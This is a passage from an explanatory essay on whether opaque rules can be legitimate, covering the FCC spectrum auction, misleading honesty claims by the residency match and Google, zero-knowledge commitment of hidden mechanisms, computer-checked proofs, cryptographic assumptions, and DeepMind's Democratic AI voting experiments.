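The best real example of a simple choice inside a complex mechanism is the spectrum auction mentioned earlier, which the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held in 2016 and 2017. Fewer people were watching television over the air, and wireless companies wanted the frequencies. But they needed the same channels across the country, so any station on one of those channels could have held out for a very high price. Congress had reduced the stations' bargaining power in 2012 by guaranteeing each one coverage on some channel, though not necessarily its current one. The FCC could therefore buy out some stations and move the others to vacant channels.

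Deciding which stations would fit was the hard part. The problem can be drawn as a graph with a dot for each station in the United States and Canada and a line between any two that could interfere with each other. The lines came from the 2.7 million constraints, such as "station A cannot use channel 20 if station B uses channel 21". Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017) report in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* that the number of conceivable channel assignments had about 4,300 digits. All three were on the team that advised the FCC on the design, so they were describing their own work.

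An obvious candidate was a Vickrey auction, which extends the second-price auction to more complex sales and is also strategy-proof. Owners would state the value of each station once. The computer would then find the set of stations to keep on the air that had the highest total value, and calculate each payment by comparing two such totals. Milgrom and Segal (2020), in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, explain why this would have failed. With 2,000 stations, an error of 1 per cent in one total would change a payment by 20 times the value of an average station. Even with enough computing power, the owners could not have checked the calculation, because the law kept the bids confidential. Leyton-Brown and colleagues feared that small broadcasters would not take part.

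The FCC chose falling offers instead. Before each cut to a station's offer, software checked whether the station could still fit on the remaining channels alongside the stations that had already quit. If it could, the station chose between the lower offer and quitting for good. If it could not, its offer froze, and the FCC would have to buy it at that price unless the agency later made more channels available for television.

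Owners needed to know only that offers never rise, that quitting is final, and that they could quit after every cut. They could then see that they should quit only when the offer fell below what the station was worth to them. Milgrom and Segal point out that this reasoning holds even for an owner who does not understand how the FCC sets the offers or does not trust it to follow its own rules.

The designers chose the general approaches for the checking software, and an automated search using machine learning looked for the best combination. In simulations the resulting program solved more than 96 per cent of problems within a minute, compared with about 80 per cent for the best existing program of the same type. The auction required about 75,000 checks, so some were likely to run out of time. When one did, the rules treated the station as if it did not fit and froze its price. This could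 cost the FCC money, but it did not change the owner's best choice.

The FCC first tried to clear 21 channels, which would have cost $86.4 billion, but wireless companies offered only $23.5 billion. It lowered the target three times and ended with 14 channels. Stations received about $10 billion of the $19.8 billion wireless companies paid, and all but 175 stations stayed on the air.

The real auction was less simple than this account suggests, and its rules ran to 230 pages. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues later wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design* that it "lacked obviously dominant strategies". Owners could also accept a smaller payment to move to a less desirable band, VHF, but many of these bids failed. An owner might therefore gain by asking to move earlier than a simple comparison of offers would suggest. Companies with several stations could sometimes raise the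 price of one by keeping another out of the auction.

The FCC had reason to offer the extra option, because leaving out the VHF band raised the cost of buying stations by 20 to 30 per cent in the team's simulations. The auction therefore shows that a very complex calculation can leave participants with an easy choice, but the choice was easy only for owners of a single station deciding between selling and staying put.

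### When the operator is wrong about honesty

Operators have told people that honesty pays when it was false. That is the problem with skipping all this and just telling people so, even if it might seem easier.

For many years, the National Resident Matching Program, which places American medical graduates in hospital jobs, told students to rank hospitals honestly. But it used a version of deferred acceptance in which hospitals make the offers, and that version is not strategy-proof for students. Suppose Ana prefers hospital X to Y and Ben prefers Y to X, while X prefers Ben and Y prefers Ana. X makes an offer to Ben and Y makes one to Ana. Neither student gets a better offer, so both end up with their second choice. If Ana lists only X, she turns Y down. Y then makes an offer to Ben, who drops X. X then makes an offer to Ana, who gets her first choice because she hid that she would have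 accepted Y.

The program had published an example that could have shown a patient reader that the procedure favoured hospitals. The Sheriff of Sodium's *The Match, Part 3* (2020), a blog post on the history of the match, recounts how Kevin Williams, later a prominent critic of the program, worked through this example, which appeared in the 1979 directory. Many of the imaginary students would have done better if students had made the offers. The program did not switch to such a procedure until 1998. Studies before the change found that it would affect fewer than one applicant in a thousand, so the error probably harmed few people, but students had been relying on a claim that most of them could not check.

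Google made a similar mistake when it began to sell advertising space by auction. The highest bidder gets the best position on the page and pays the second-highest bid for each click, the second-highest bidder gets the next position and pays the third-highest bid, and so on. This looks like a second-price auction, but *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) shows that honest bidding is not an equilibrium, because an advertiser may do better by bidding dishonestly even if everyone else bids honestly.

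Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks and the next one 80. Three advertisers value a click at $10, $8 and $2. If all three bid honestly, the first gets the top position at $8 a click and gains $200. If it bid $5 instead, it would get the lower position at $2 a click and gain $640.

Google's advertising told customers that the auction used "Nobel Prize-winning economic theory". The residency match, after it had adopted a better procedure, also mentioned a Nobel Prize when it advised students to rank honestly. Its advice was now correct for practical purposes, although an applicant still has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain by misreporting, because couples can apply together. A student or advertiser who read both messages would have had no way to tell which was true. Li believes that both false claims were honest mistakes, so the operators' good intentions would not have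 protected anyone.

This is a serious objection to a version of the view that lets people rely on the operator's word. It is much weaker against obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, because participants can work out the best choice themselves and would notice if the operator broke the few promises that choice depends on. Menu descriptions fall in between, because they make the argument for honesty easy to follow, but the match could have published one in good faith while its software did something else. For deferred acceptance and many other useful mechanisms, someone other than the participant has to confirm that the claim is true.

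### Easy choices under unfair rules

A participant who knows what to do may still not know whether the rule is fair. Suppose a district lets families choose schools one at a time, and each picks its favourite from those with places left. This procedure passes the strictest of Pycia and Troyan's tests, even if the district lets the richest families choose first. The last family would then have good reason to complain, even though it would know how to act.

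In the spectrum auction, the unfairness could have been harder to see. Leyton-Brown and colleagues give an example with three stations in a line, where the middle one interferes with both neighbours. Only one channel is left, so either the outer stations share it or the middle one gets it. Say the northern station is worth $5 million to its owner, the southern one $4 million and the middle one $7 million.

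If all three get the same falling offers, the middle station quits first, at $7 million. The outer two no longer fit, so the FCC buys them for $7 million each. If the FCC instead multiplies every offer to the middle station by 1.5, the northern station quits first, when its offer reaches $5 million and the middle station's is $7.5 million. The middle station no longer fits, so the FCC buys it for $7.5 million, and the other two stay on the air without payment. The multiplier saves the FCC $6.5 million and changes who gets paid, but each owner should bid the same with or without it.

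The FCC did use such multipliers, based on how many people a station reached and how many other stations it could interfere with, so stations with smaller audiences got lower offers. This was politically contentious, and the designers' later simulations did not settle whether it saved money. Removing audience size from the formula raised costs under one set of assumptions about what stations were worth and slightly lowered them under another. Knowing when to quit would not have helped an owner judge the policy.

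People also disagreed about who had profited. Weyl and the journalist Stefano Feltri accused Milgrom of benefiting former business associates and the hedge funds they advised. Milgrom (2020), in *The Market Design Community and the Broadcast Incentive Auction*, rejected this as a "conspiratorial narrative". The ease of bidding doesn't show which side was right. Falling offers may make such disputes harder to resolve, because a winner reveals only that it would accept the final price, not how little it would have taken. Milgrom and Segal count this privacy as an advantage, partly because it lets the auctioneer conceal "politically sensitive windfalls".

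The view is least useful to people who have no real choice to make. The Australians who received mistaken demands to repay benefits needed to know how the government had estimated their income and how to show that the estimate was wrong, not advice on strategy.

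## The view that checking can replace understanding

The residency match and Google both told people that honesty was their best strategy when it was not, and few of those people could check. Proof could replace the operator's word. On this view, a government or company may use a rule that nobody can understand if somebody has proved the properties that matter and each participant gets evidence that their result came from the rule the operator committed to in advance. Of the four senses of legible, the essential one is the ability to detect a departure from that rule. Participants also know how to act if one of the proved properties is strategy-proofness.

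### Committing to a rule without showing it

An operator normally commits to a rule by publishing it. People can study the rule beforehand and check the results against it afterwards, but they may also learn things the operator wanted to keep private. For example, a seller that posts the most profitable price may reveal its costs.

The older solution is a trusted go-between. The poet Goethe wanted to find out how much his publisher would pay for a poem, so he left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that.

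Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, show how an operator can manage without a go-between. Their protocol uses zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a statement is true that reveal nothing else. It has four main steps:

1. **Commitment.** The operator publishes a string of numbers that fixes the rule without revealing it, like a locked box that nobody can tamper with.
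2. **Proof of properties.** With it, the operator publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in the box has certain properties. It might be strategy-proof (economists also say "incentive compatible") and never leave an honest participant worse off than staying out.
3. **Report.** Participants check the proof and decide whether to take part. Those who do report their preferences as usual.
4. **Outcome with proof.** The operator announces the outcome, along with a second zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule produces it from these reports.

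Nobody sees the rule itself. Canetti and colleagues designed the protocol to protect secrets, but it works for any rule a computer can run, including one too complex for people to understand. A school district could even hide whether it was using deferred acceptance or another procedure.

### A seller with a hidden price

In the simplest example, a seller fixes a secret price and a buyer then says what the item is worth to them. If the price is at or below that value, the seller reveals the price and the sale goes ahead. Otherwise there is no sale, and the buyer should learn only that the price was higher.

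Suppose the price can be any whole number of dollars from 0 to 7, and the seller chooses $6, which is 110 in binary. The seller commits to each digit separately, using a large public prime q and two public random numbers, g and h. For each digit the seller picks a secret power ρ and publishes

C = g^ρ mod q if the digit is 0, or C = h^ρ mod q if the digit is 1,

where "mod q" means the remainder after dividing by q.

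For example, let q be 23, g be 2 and h be 3. To commit to a 1 with the secret power 4, the seller calculates 3⁴ = 81 and publishes the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 12. But 2¹⁰ = 1,024 also leaves a remainder of 12, so a buyer who sees the 12 cannot tell whether it stands for a 0 or a 1.

A seller who knew both powers could cheat by waiting for the buyer's report and then presenting the 12 as whichever digit was more profitable. Anyone can find both powers by trial and error when the prime is as small as 23. Finding them for a large enough prime means solving the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody has published a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer.

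If the buyer values the item at $7, the seller reveals the price and the secret powers, and the buyer repeats the calculation. If the buyer values it at $4, the seller has to show that the price is at least $5, which is 101 in binary. A three-digit binary number is at least 101 exactly when its first digit is 1 and so is at least one of the other two. So the seller proves that it knows a power of h behind the first commitment, and a power of h behind the second or third, without revealing which. The buyer learns that the price is $5, $6 or $7.

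To prove that it knows the power behind the 12 without revealing it, the seller can use a standard exchange:

1. The seller picks another secret power, say 7, and sends the remainder of 3⁷, which is 2.
2. The buyer replies with a random number, say 5.
3. The seller calculates 7 + 5 × 4 = 27 and sends 5, because powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps here and 27 is 5 more than 22.
4. The buyer checks that 3⁵ and 2 × 12⁵ leave the same remainder. Both leave 13.

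A seller who did not know the 4 could prepare for only one of the 11 numbers the buyer might send. With a large prime in place of 11, the chance of guessing correctly is negligible. The buyer learns nothing about the 4 because the random 7 disguises it. To prove a claim about "the second or third" digit, the seller runs two exchanges at once, and the buyer chooses only the sum of the two random numbers. The seller can then prepare a false answer for one digit but has to answer honestly for the other. In the general protocol, a single message from the operator replaces these exchanges.

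Selling at a single hidden price is strategy-proof whatever the price is, so the seller doesn't have to prove that it is, but other rules need a proof. Suppose the seller splits the item into two 50 per cent chances of winning it, each with its own hidden price. The rule sells the first chance if half the buyer's reported value covers the first price, and adds the second if that half also covers the second price. With prices of $3 and $1, a buyer who truthfully reports a value of $5 gets nothing, because $2.50 is less than $3. By claiming a value of $6, the same buyer would get the item for $4. Canetti and colleagues prove that honesty is always best exactly when the first price is no higher than the second. The seller can prove that the prices meet this condition by comparing their hidden digits, without revealing either price.

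### What the protocol guarantees

The general protocol's two main guarantees both assume a limit B on the computing power of anyone trying to cheat and allow a very small probability of failure, ε.

"Committing" protects participants. Whatever an operator within the limit B does, there is some rule that has the promised properties and does not depend on anyone's report, such that

Pr(all checks pass, but the outcome is not the one this rule gives) ≤ ε.

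"Hiding" protects the operator. Take any two rules with the promised properties, and a program within the limit B that reads the published messages and guesses which rule the operator used. Let p₁ be the probability that it answers "the first" when that is correct, and p₂ the probability that it answers "the first" when the operator used the second. Then

|p₁ − p₂| ≤ ε.

This also holds after the outcome is public, as long as both rules would have produced that outcome. Participants can still draw conclusions from the outcome itself.

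The guarantees depend on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve in practice. The general protocol can use any one of four assumptions:

- **RSA:** nobody can undo RSA encryption without the key. Anyone who could factor very large numbers could do so.
- **Learning with errors (LWE):** nobody can recover a secret from many linear equations that contain small random errors.
- **Decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) with learning parity with noise (LPN):** the first is a relative of the discrete logarithm problem, and the second is a version of LWE with binary digits.
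- **Bilinear DDH:** a variant of DDH for special elliptic curves, which are mathematical structures widely used in encryption.

The protocol hides the rule, but its basic form makes the reports public. A tax office using that form would have to publish everyone's income. Cryptographers can hide the reports too, but Canetti and colleagues warn that this gives participants new moves and can weaken their incentive to be honest.

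### Proving what the code does

An operator with nothing to keep secret can publish its code and prove properties of it directly. This method, called formal verification, requires a program, a specification of what the program should do, and a proof that the program does it, all in a language a computer can check. Unlike testing, a proof covers every case, including those nobody tries.

For a second-price auction, the specification might be that a bidder who values the item at any amount v gains at least as much by bidding v as by bidding any other amount, whatever the highest rival bid is. The proof is the earlier case-by-case argument for honest bidding, with v in place of $40. A small program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. People have to read the specification and trust the checker, but they don't have to read the code or the proof.

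The proof can be short even if the rule contains a neural network. Suppose a network sets a bidder's price using only the other people's bids, and a few lines of ordinary code sell to the bidder if their bid is at least that price. Honest bidding is then best whatever the network calculates, so the proof can ignore the weights. But with some prices, the code might sell one object to two bidders. Ruling that out would require proving something about the weights or adding code that prevents it without giving bidders a reason to lie. The proof can't ignore the weights in RegretNet, because its network sets winners and payments from all the bids together. If training leaves any regret, no proof of strategy-proofness can exist.

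### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians recently accepted a major result this way. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof and made it public on 20 November 2026. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that there was no paper to read. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for computer-checked mathematics.

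A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, declared "full confidence" in it. They gave four reasons:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly that statement.
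- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Nobody had to read all 17 million lines of the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* counts 175,187 files, and two short ones contain everything Alpöge claims to prove. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland 2026) lists several checks, including one in which an independent checker checked the whole proof in under half an hour. The communities were certain the result was true before anyone had explained why, though they said they looked forward to explanations of the proof's new ideas.

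A public institution could copy much of this. The claim that a rule is strategy-proof fits on a page even when the rule itself fills a hard disk, and rival groups could check the proof with separate software. Auction theorists could accept such a claim for the same reasons that number theorists accepted Alpöge's.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Mathematicians already agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of it more than a year before the proof. People do not agree in the same way on what makes a tax fair. A theorem also needs no data about people, whereas a school assignment depends on addresses and priorities that may be wrong. A proof that the district applied its rule correctly would be valid even if the address was wrong. Finally, a theorem doesn't govern anyone,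 but a family that has lost a school place may want a reason for the decision, and a certificate of correctness does not provide one.

### Properties nobody specified

A proof covers only the properties somebody thought to write down. A district that lets families choose schools in turn, richest first, can prove that its procedure is strategy-proof. If it also hides the procedure, families may never learn why the rich do so well. In the Australian benefits case, the government could have proved that each mistaken demand followed from its averaging rule.

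Even in mathematics, as Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out, no machine can check that a formal statement means what people intend. If the statement is too strong, the proof fails and somebody notices, but if it is too weak, the proof succeeds and the mistake can go unnoticed.

Defenders of the view can reply that the public may demand proof of more properties. Canetti and colleagues say their method could also prove that a matching rule is stable, that a trading rule balances its budget or that a voting rule meets a given standard of fairness. A company could prove to a regulator, without revealing trade secrets, that its auction obeys the law. A page of such properties is much easier to debate than a million weights. But Canetti and colleagues accept that some legal requirements are too hard to formalise, and that a regulator may care about the spirit of the law as well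 as its letter. In those cases somebody may have to look at the rule itself.

The reply also depends on people knowing which properties to ask for, and they often find out only by examining a rule or its results. Critics can run thousands of imaginary families through an unreadable rule to see whether wealth makes a difference, but only if the operator publishes it. Public bodies therefore have good reason to publish their rules as well as prove things about them. Secrecy is easier to defend where people could exploit a public rule, as when a tax office decides whom to audit.

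### Who runs the checker

Most people cannot check a zero-knowledge proof or install Lean, so they see only a message that the check has passed. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (Dowding and Taylor, 2024) compares people who use an algorithm to customers of a car mechanic, who have to trust the mechanic because they do not understand engines. The paper concludes that trust has to come from institutions that help people judge algorithms and choose between them.

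Canetti and colleagues answer with the example of web browsers. Few people understand the encryption behind the lock icon, but the public has relied on it for three decades because reputable organisations write the software and independent experts audit it. The organisation that writes the checking software would never see the hidden rule, so it could not leak the rule as Goethe's lawyer leaked the price. Participants could also use different software from the operator's.

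This reply is good when several independent groups run the checks. Anyone can repeat a check, and one honest group that finds a failure can show it to everyone. A trade union or newspaper could run the checks for its members or readers without understanding the rule. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis attracted dozens of volunteers because the problem was famous, and a small school district might attract none. The reply also would not satisfy the German Federal Constitutional Court, which held that voters must be able to check an election without expert knowledge. For school places, simpler devices, such as published cutoffs, let families do some of the checking themselves.

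### When hard problems become easier

Nobody has proved that the problems behind the protocol are hard. Cryptographers rely on a long record of failed attempts to solve them, and AI has made such records less reassuring. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a prominent assumption in complexity theory. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of making a list of short logical conditions true all at once, grows exponentially in the worst case. More precisely, it grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above zero. The new algorithms are faster than that for large enough n.

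The Exponential Time Hypothesis is not one of the protocol's four assumptions, and its refutation does not by itself break any of them. An algorithm can run faster than exponential time and still be far too slow to use. RSA and the discrete logarithm problem in the price example have faced attacks of this kind for decades, and engineers respond by using larger numbers.

Researchers have since extended the technique to discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. Kanno (菅野, 2026), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, applied one of these papers to the widely used curve P-256 and found that a single step of the attack would take far more computation than the best older attack. Kanno saw no reason to lower the estimate of the curve's security but could not rule out faster versions. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under Smart's direction,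 extends the technique to LWE under further assumptions, but the new method would be faster than older ones only for astronomically large problems.

Other discoveries are more worrying. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI-found algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve structured versions of LWE much faster than anyone had expected. The algorithm is still impractical, and the general version of LWE apparently remains unbroken. In early December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged a rapid move to encryption that can resist quantum computers, after AI companies privately disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) replies that the NSA already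 recommended larger curves, so the wording doesn't settle the matter. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that British officials see "no immediate threat".

| Assumption | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| RSA | The NSA accepts it as a stopgap, but a large quantum computer would break it |
| LWE | The general version apparently stands; structured versions are vulnerable to quantum computers |
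| DDH with LPN | DDH is in doubt on 256-bit elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer would break it |
| Bilinear DDH | It usually relies on curves of about 256 bits, and the NSA tells operators to look for systems of this type |

General LWE therefore looks like the safest of the four. An operator that knew of an unpublished attack could cheat while every check passed. In the price example, the operator could wait for the buyer's report and then "reveal" a price equal to that report. Governments are likely to operate mechanisms and are among the first to hear of such attacks. But an attack discovered years after a sale would not let anyone change its price.

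A design can also fail when its underlying assumption is sound. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find flaws in eight published cryptographic designs. One was a commitment scheme that could be opened to reveal any message, so a seller using it would not have been committed to any price. In every case the flaw was in what the designers had built on top of the hard problem.

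These dangers affect hidden rules much more than published ones. A computer-checked proof that a published auction is strategy-proof does not depend on any problem being hard, and it would remain valid even if all four assumptions failed.

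## The view that results and consent are enough

On the most permissive view, a government or company may use any rule that works better than the alternatives, as long as the people who live under it choose it. The rule does not have to be legible in any of the four senses, and people do not need even the evidence that proofs and commitments give about a rule they cannot read.

Some writers would go further and drop the consent condition. *AI, democracy, and the importance of asking the right questions* (2021) argues that we should look for ways to replace democratic systems with better alternatives that use AI. But a rule may raise total income at some people's expense. Whether it is better then depends on whom one asks, and asking for consent lets the people affected decide.

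### Judging a rule by its results

The argument from results draws on medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies patients' moods. Experience and trials gave them good reason to prescribe both anyway.

Explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

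On this argument, a neural network that reads medical scans is much like lithium. Nobody can explain its answers, but researchers can test it on thousands of scans with known diagnoses and compare its mistakes with those of doctors. If it makes fewer, a hospital that insists on a simpler program will miss diseases it could have caught. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply to writers who call such insistence a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate ones, and that this preference alone gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems, because an accurate program helps nobody if doctors refuse to use it.

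Good results also justify using a system only for the task it was tested on. One neural network was more accurate than the alternatives at predicting which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk. They did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered patients with asthma.

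Mechanisms are harder to test than scans because people change their reports in response to the rule, which can distort the measure of success. Suppose a school district judges its assignment rule by how many students get the school they listed first. In the earlier example with three schools, two of the three students get their first-listed school under immediate acceptance if student 2 strategically lists B first. Only one does under deferred acceptance with honest lists, even though each student is assigned to the same school under both rules.

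A trial also cannot settle whether people should want a tax that raises both output and inequality.

### The double standard argument

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) give another reason to be sceptical of demands for transparency. They argue that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Recruiters often choose between candidates without explaining why, and people who do give reasons may not know what influenced them.

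Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in three steps:

- Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
- If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI systems should be more transparent.
- The worry is therefore a mistake.

Hill rejects this argument. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that algorithms should be held to a higher standard in some situations. The argument's second step is easy to doubt, because if judges and algorithms are equally opaque, people may have reason to demand more of both. An algorithm can also repeat one hidden mistake in every case, a danger the German court saw in voting software.

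Mechanisms are more closely comparable to existing rules, and defenders of the argument have plenty of evidence that people often don't understand the rules they already live under. Few Americans, for example, understand their tax system. In 2024, Callaway, McBride and colleagues, in *National Tax Literacy Poll*, analysed 2,064 people's answers to five factual questions on matters such as the top rate of income tax. They found that 57 per cent got at most one question right, and only 2 per cent got four or five. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 55 per cent still got at most one right.

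Other surveys have found similar results. The Hoover Institution asked 26 questions about tax law, and 74 per cent of people got fewer than half right, even though the researchers accepted any percentage within ten points of the correct one. *Measuring Tax Literacy in a Politically Charged Climate* cites a 2018 study in which 85 per cent of people overstated their average income tax rate.

TaxProf Blog (2026) warns that survey data can lose context and nuance. Someone who gets a survey's tax questions wrong may still pay the right tax with the help of software or an accountant. But some misunderstandings could affect what people do. The Tax Foundation reported that over half of respondents to its 2024 poll did not know how tax brackets work. Suppose the rate is 10 per cent on income up to $50,000 and 20 per cent on anything above that. A worker whose pay rises from $50,000 to $51,000 owes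 an extra $200. A worker who thinks the higher rate applies to the whole income will expect to owe an extra $5,200, and may turn down the raise.

If a government may tax people under a code that few of them understand, it seems arbitrary to forbid a better code because an AI system designed it and few people understand it either.

The usual reply is that somebody can read the existing rules, amend them and challenge them in court. An accountant can look up the section behind a bill. A legislator who dislikes a rate can propose a different one, and a taxpayer can argue that an official has misread a word. If a neural network calculated the tax, no single weight would stand for a rate or an exemption. Changing a rule would mean retraining the network, which might also change how it treats people in ways nobody had asked for.

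This reply is not an objection to every rule that AI designs. The AI Economist, for example, sets tax rates for ordinary income brackets, and a legislature could debate and amend those rates like any others.

The tax code is also a poor benchmark, because the people who live under it are unhappy with it. In the 2024 poll, 66 per cent called it overly complex and 88 per cent said it needed reform. Understanding also varied with income. Among people with household incomes between $100,000 and $149,999, 66 per cent understood tax brackets, compared with 28 per cent of those below $25,000. If old and new rules should meet the same standard, that may be a reason to simplify the tax code.

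### An AI system that designs rules to win votes

The best evidence that people would choose a rule designed by AI comes from *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022). The team, mostly from Google's AI company DeepMind, trained a system to design a rule that people would vote for.

The experiment used a game for four players that lasts ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive a smaller amount, such as 4 each, though in some groups everyone receives 10. Players privately decide how many coins to put into a common fund and keep the rest. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it among the players. They earn real money from the game.

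Koster and colleagues began with three rules that people had already devised. The first divides the fund equally. The second, which they call libertarian, pays players 1.6 coins for each coin they put in. The third, which they call liberal egalitarian, pays players in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they put in. The table shows what each rule would pay in a round where the four players put in 10, 4, 2 and 0 coins and the fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6.

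| Coins received | Coins put in | Equal shares | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.4 | 16 | 10.24 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 10.24 |
| 4 | 2 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 5.12 |
| 4 | 0 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule has a weakness. With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they put in, so everyone is tempted to keep their coins and take a share of what others contribute. Contributions fell over the ten rounds when people played under this rule. The libertarian rule encourages people to contribute but preserves the inequality they started with. The liberal egalitarian rule helps poorer players, but the richest player in the table gets back barely more than they put in. In the experiment, rich players did not learn to contribute more under this rule, which left less to share.

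To find a better rule, the researchers first trained neural networks to imitate human players, using data from about 4,000 earlier participants. Training the system on real people would have taken too long and cost too much. The simulated players also voted. For each rule, a simulated player's payout in every round was divided by the coins it had received, and the results were added up. If the totals were a for rule A and b for rule B, the player voted for A with probability

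p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(a − b))).

When the totals were equal, each rule had a 50 per cent chance, and when A led by 1, its chance was about 80 per cent. The new rule was itself a neural network that took in every player's coins and contributions and returned each player's share of the fund. Reinforcement learning adjusted it to win as many votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament.

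New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order, and voted for the one they wanted to play under again. A lottery weighted by the votes chose the rule for four final rounds, so a rule with three of the four votes had a 75 per cent chance. This meant nobody could gain by voting dishonestly.

| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
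| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The referees were 61 former players who divided the fund themselves. They had up to an hour of training and earned £2 for every vote they won. Compared with the AI's rule, they did too little to reward poorer players who gave generously.

The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, because it paid players according to how much they put in relative to what they had. But it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. Koster and colleagues could describe the rule this simply in part because they had given the network no memory of earlier rounds.

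The AI's rule did worst where inequality was greatest. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), it won only 43.5 per cent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule when one player received 10 coins and the others 2 each, compared with 64.5 per cent when everybody received 10.

### Starting from random rules

The researchers helped the AI system by choosing the rules it competed against. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise without that help. At first, groups played two games under the same random rule, so the games differed only in how the players behaved, and then voted for the game they preferred. A model learned from these votes what people liked. The system then trained by competing against copies of itself for simulated votes, and new groups played under the improved rule.

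After seven cycles and 1,656 participants, the system produced a rule much like the earlier one, so the first result did not depend on the researchers' choice of opponent. In a new test, the rule won 54.3 per cent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The method would be hard to use outside a laboratory, because people have to live under unfinished rules while the system learns. A government, for example, could hardly start with a random tax schedule. Balaguer and colleagues accept that the method is suitable only where it is safe to experiment.

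### What the voters agreed to

In some ways the players were better informed than most voters. They had tried both options, and after every round they saw what all four players had put in and received. But nobody told them what either rule was or who had designed it.

The players seem to have voted mainly on their own expected earnings. In a questionnaire after the vote, the best predictor of their choices was which rule they thought would make them individually better off, although their views on fairness mattered too. They also rated the AI's rule as more transparent and predictable than equal shares, even though equal shares is a very simple rule that divides the fund by four. Perhaps they rated the AI's rule highly because they liked it. Either way, it would be risky to treat people's belief that they understand a rule as evidence that they do.

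Informed consent does not normally require understanding how something works. A patient can agree to take lithium without knowing why it helps, as long as a doctor explains the likely benefits and the risks. Trying it for a week would be a poor substitute for that explanation, because some side effects are rare or take longer to appear.

Ten rounds of a game have the same limitation. If everybody in a group always put in most of their coins, they would never discover that the AI's rule pays almost nothing to people who give little. Somebody might vote for a similar rule in real life while healthy, and find this out only when medical bills forced them to contribute less. The players needed somebody to tell them about the threshold before they could agree to the rule itself and not just to their experience of it.

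The researchers could have done that, because they could describe the rule. With a rule that nobody can describe, voters would have to rely on tests with imaginary cases, which might miss some of the risks.

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling the method democratic. They argue that democracy also needs leaders, organisations that represent different groups, and deliberation, during which people may change their minds. A system that adds up people's existing preferences does not allow for this. The players could choose between two rules, but they could not propose a third or amend either one. People also need to be able to say what a rule does in order to argue about it.

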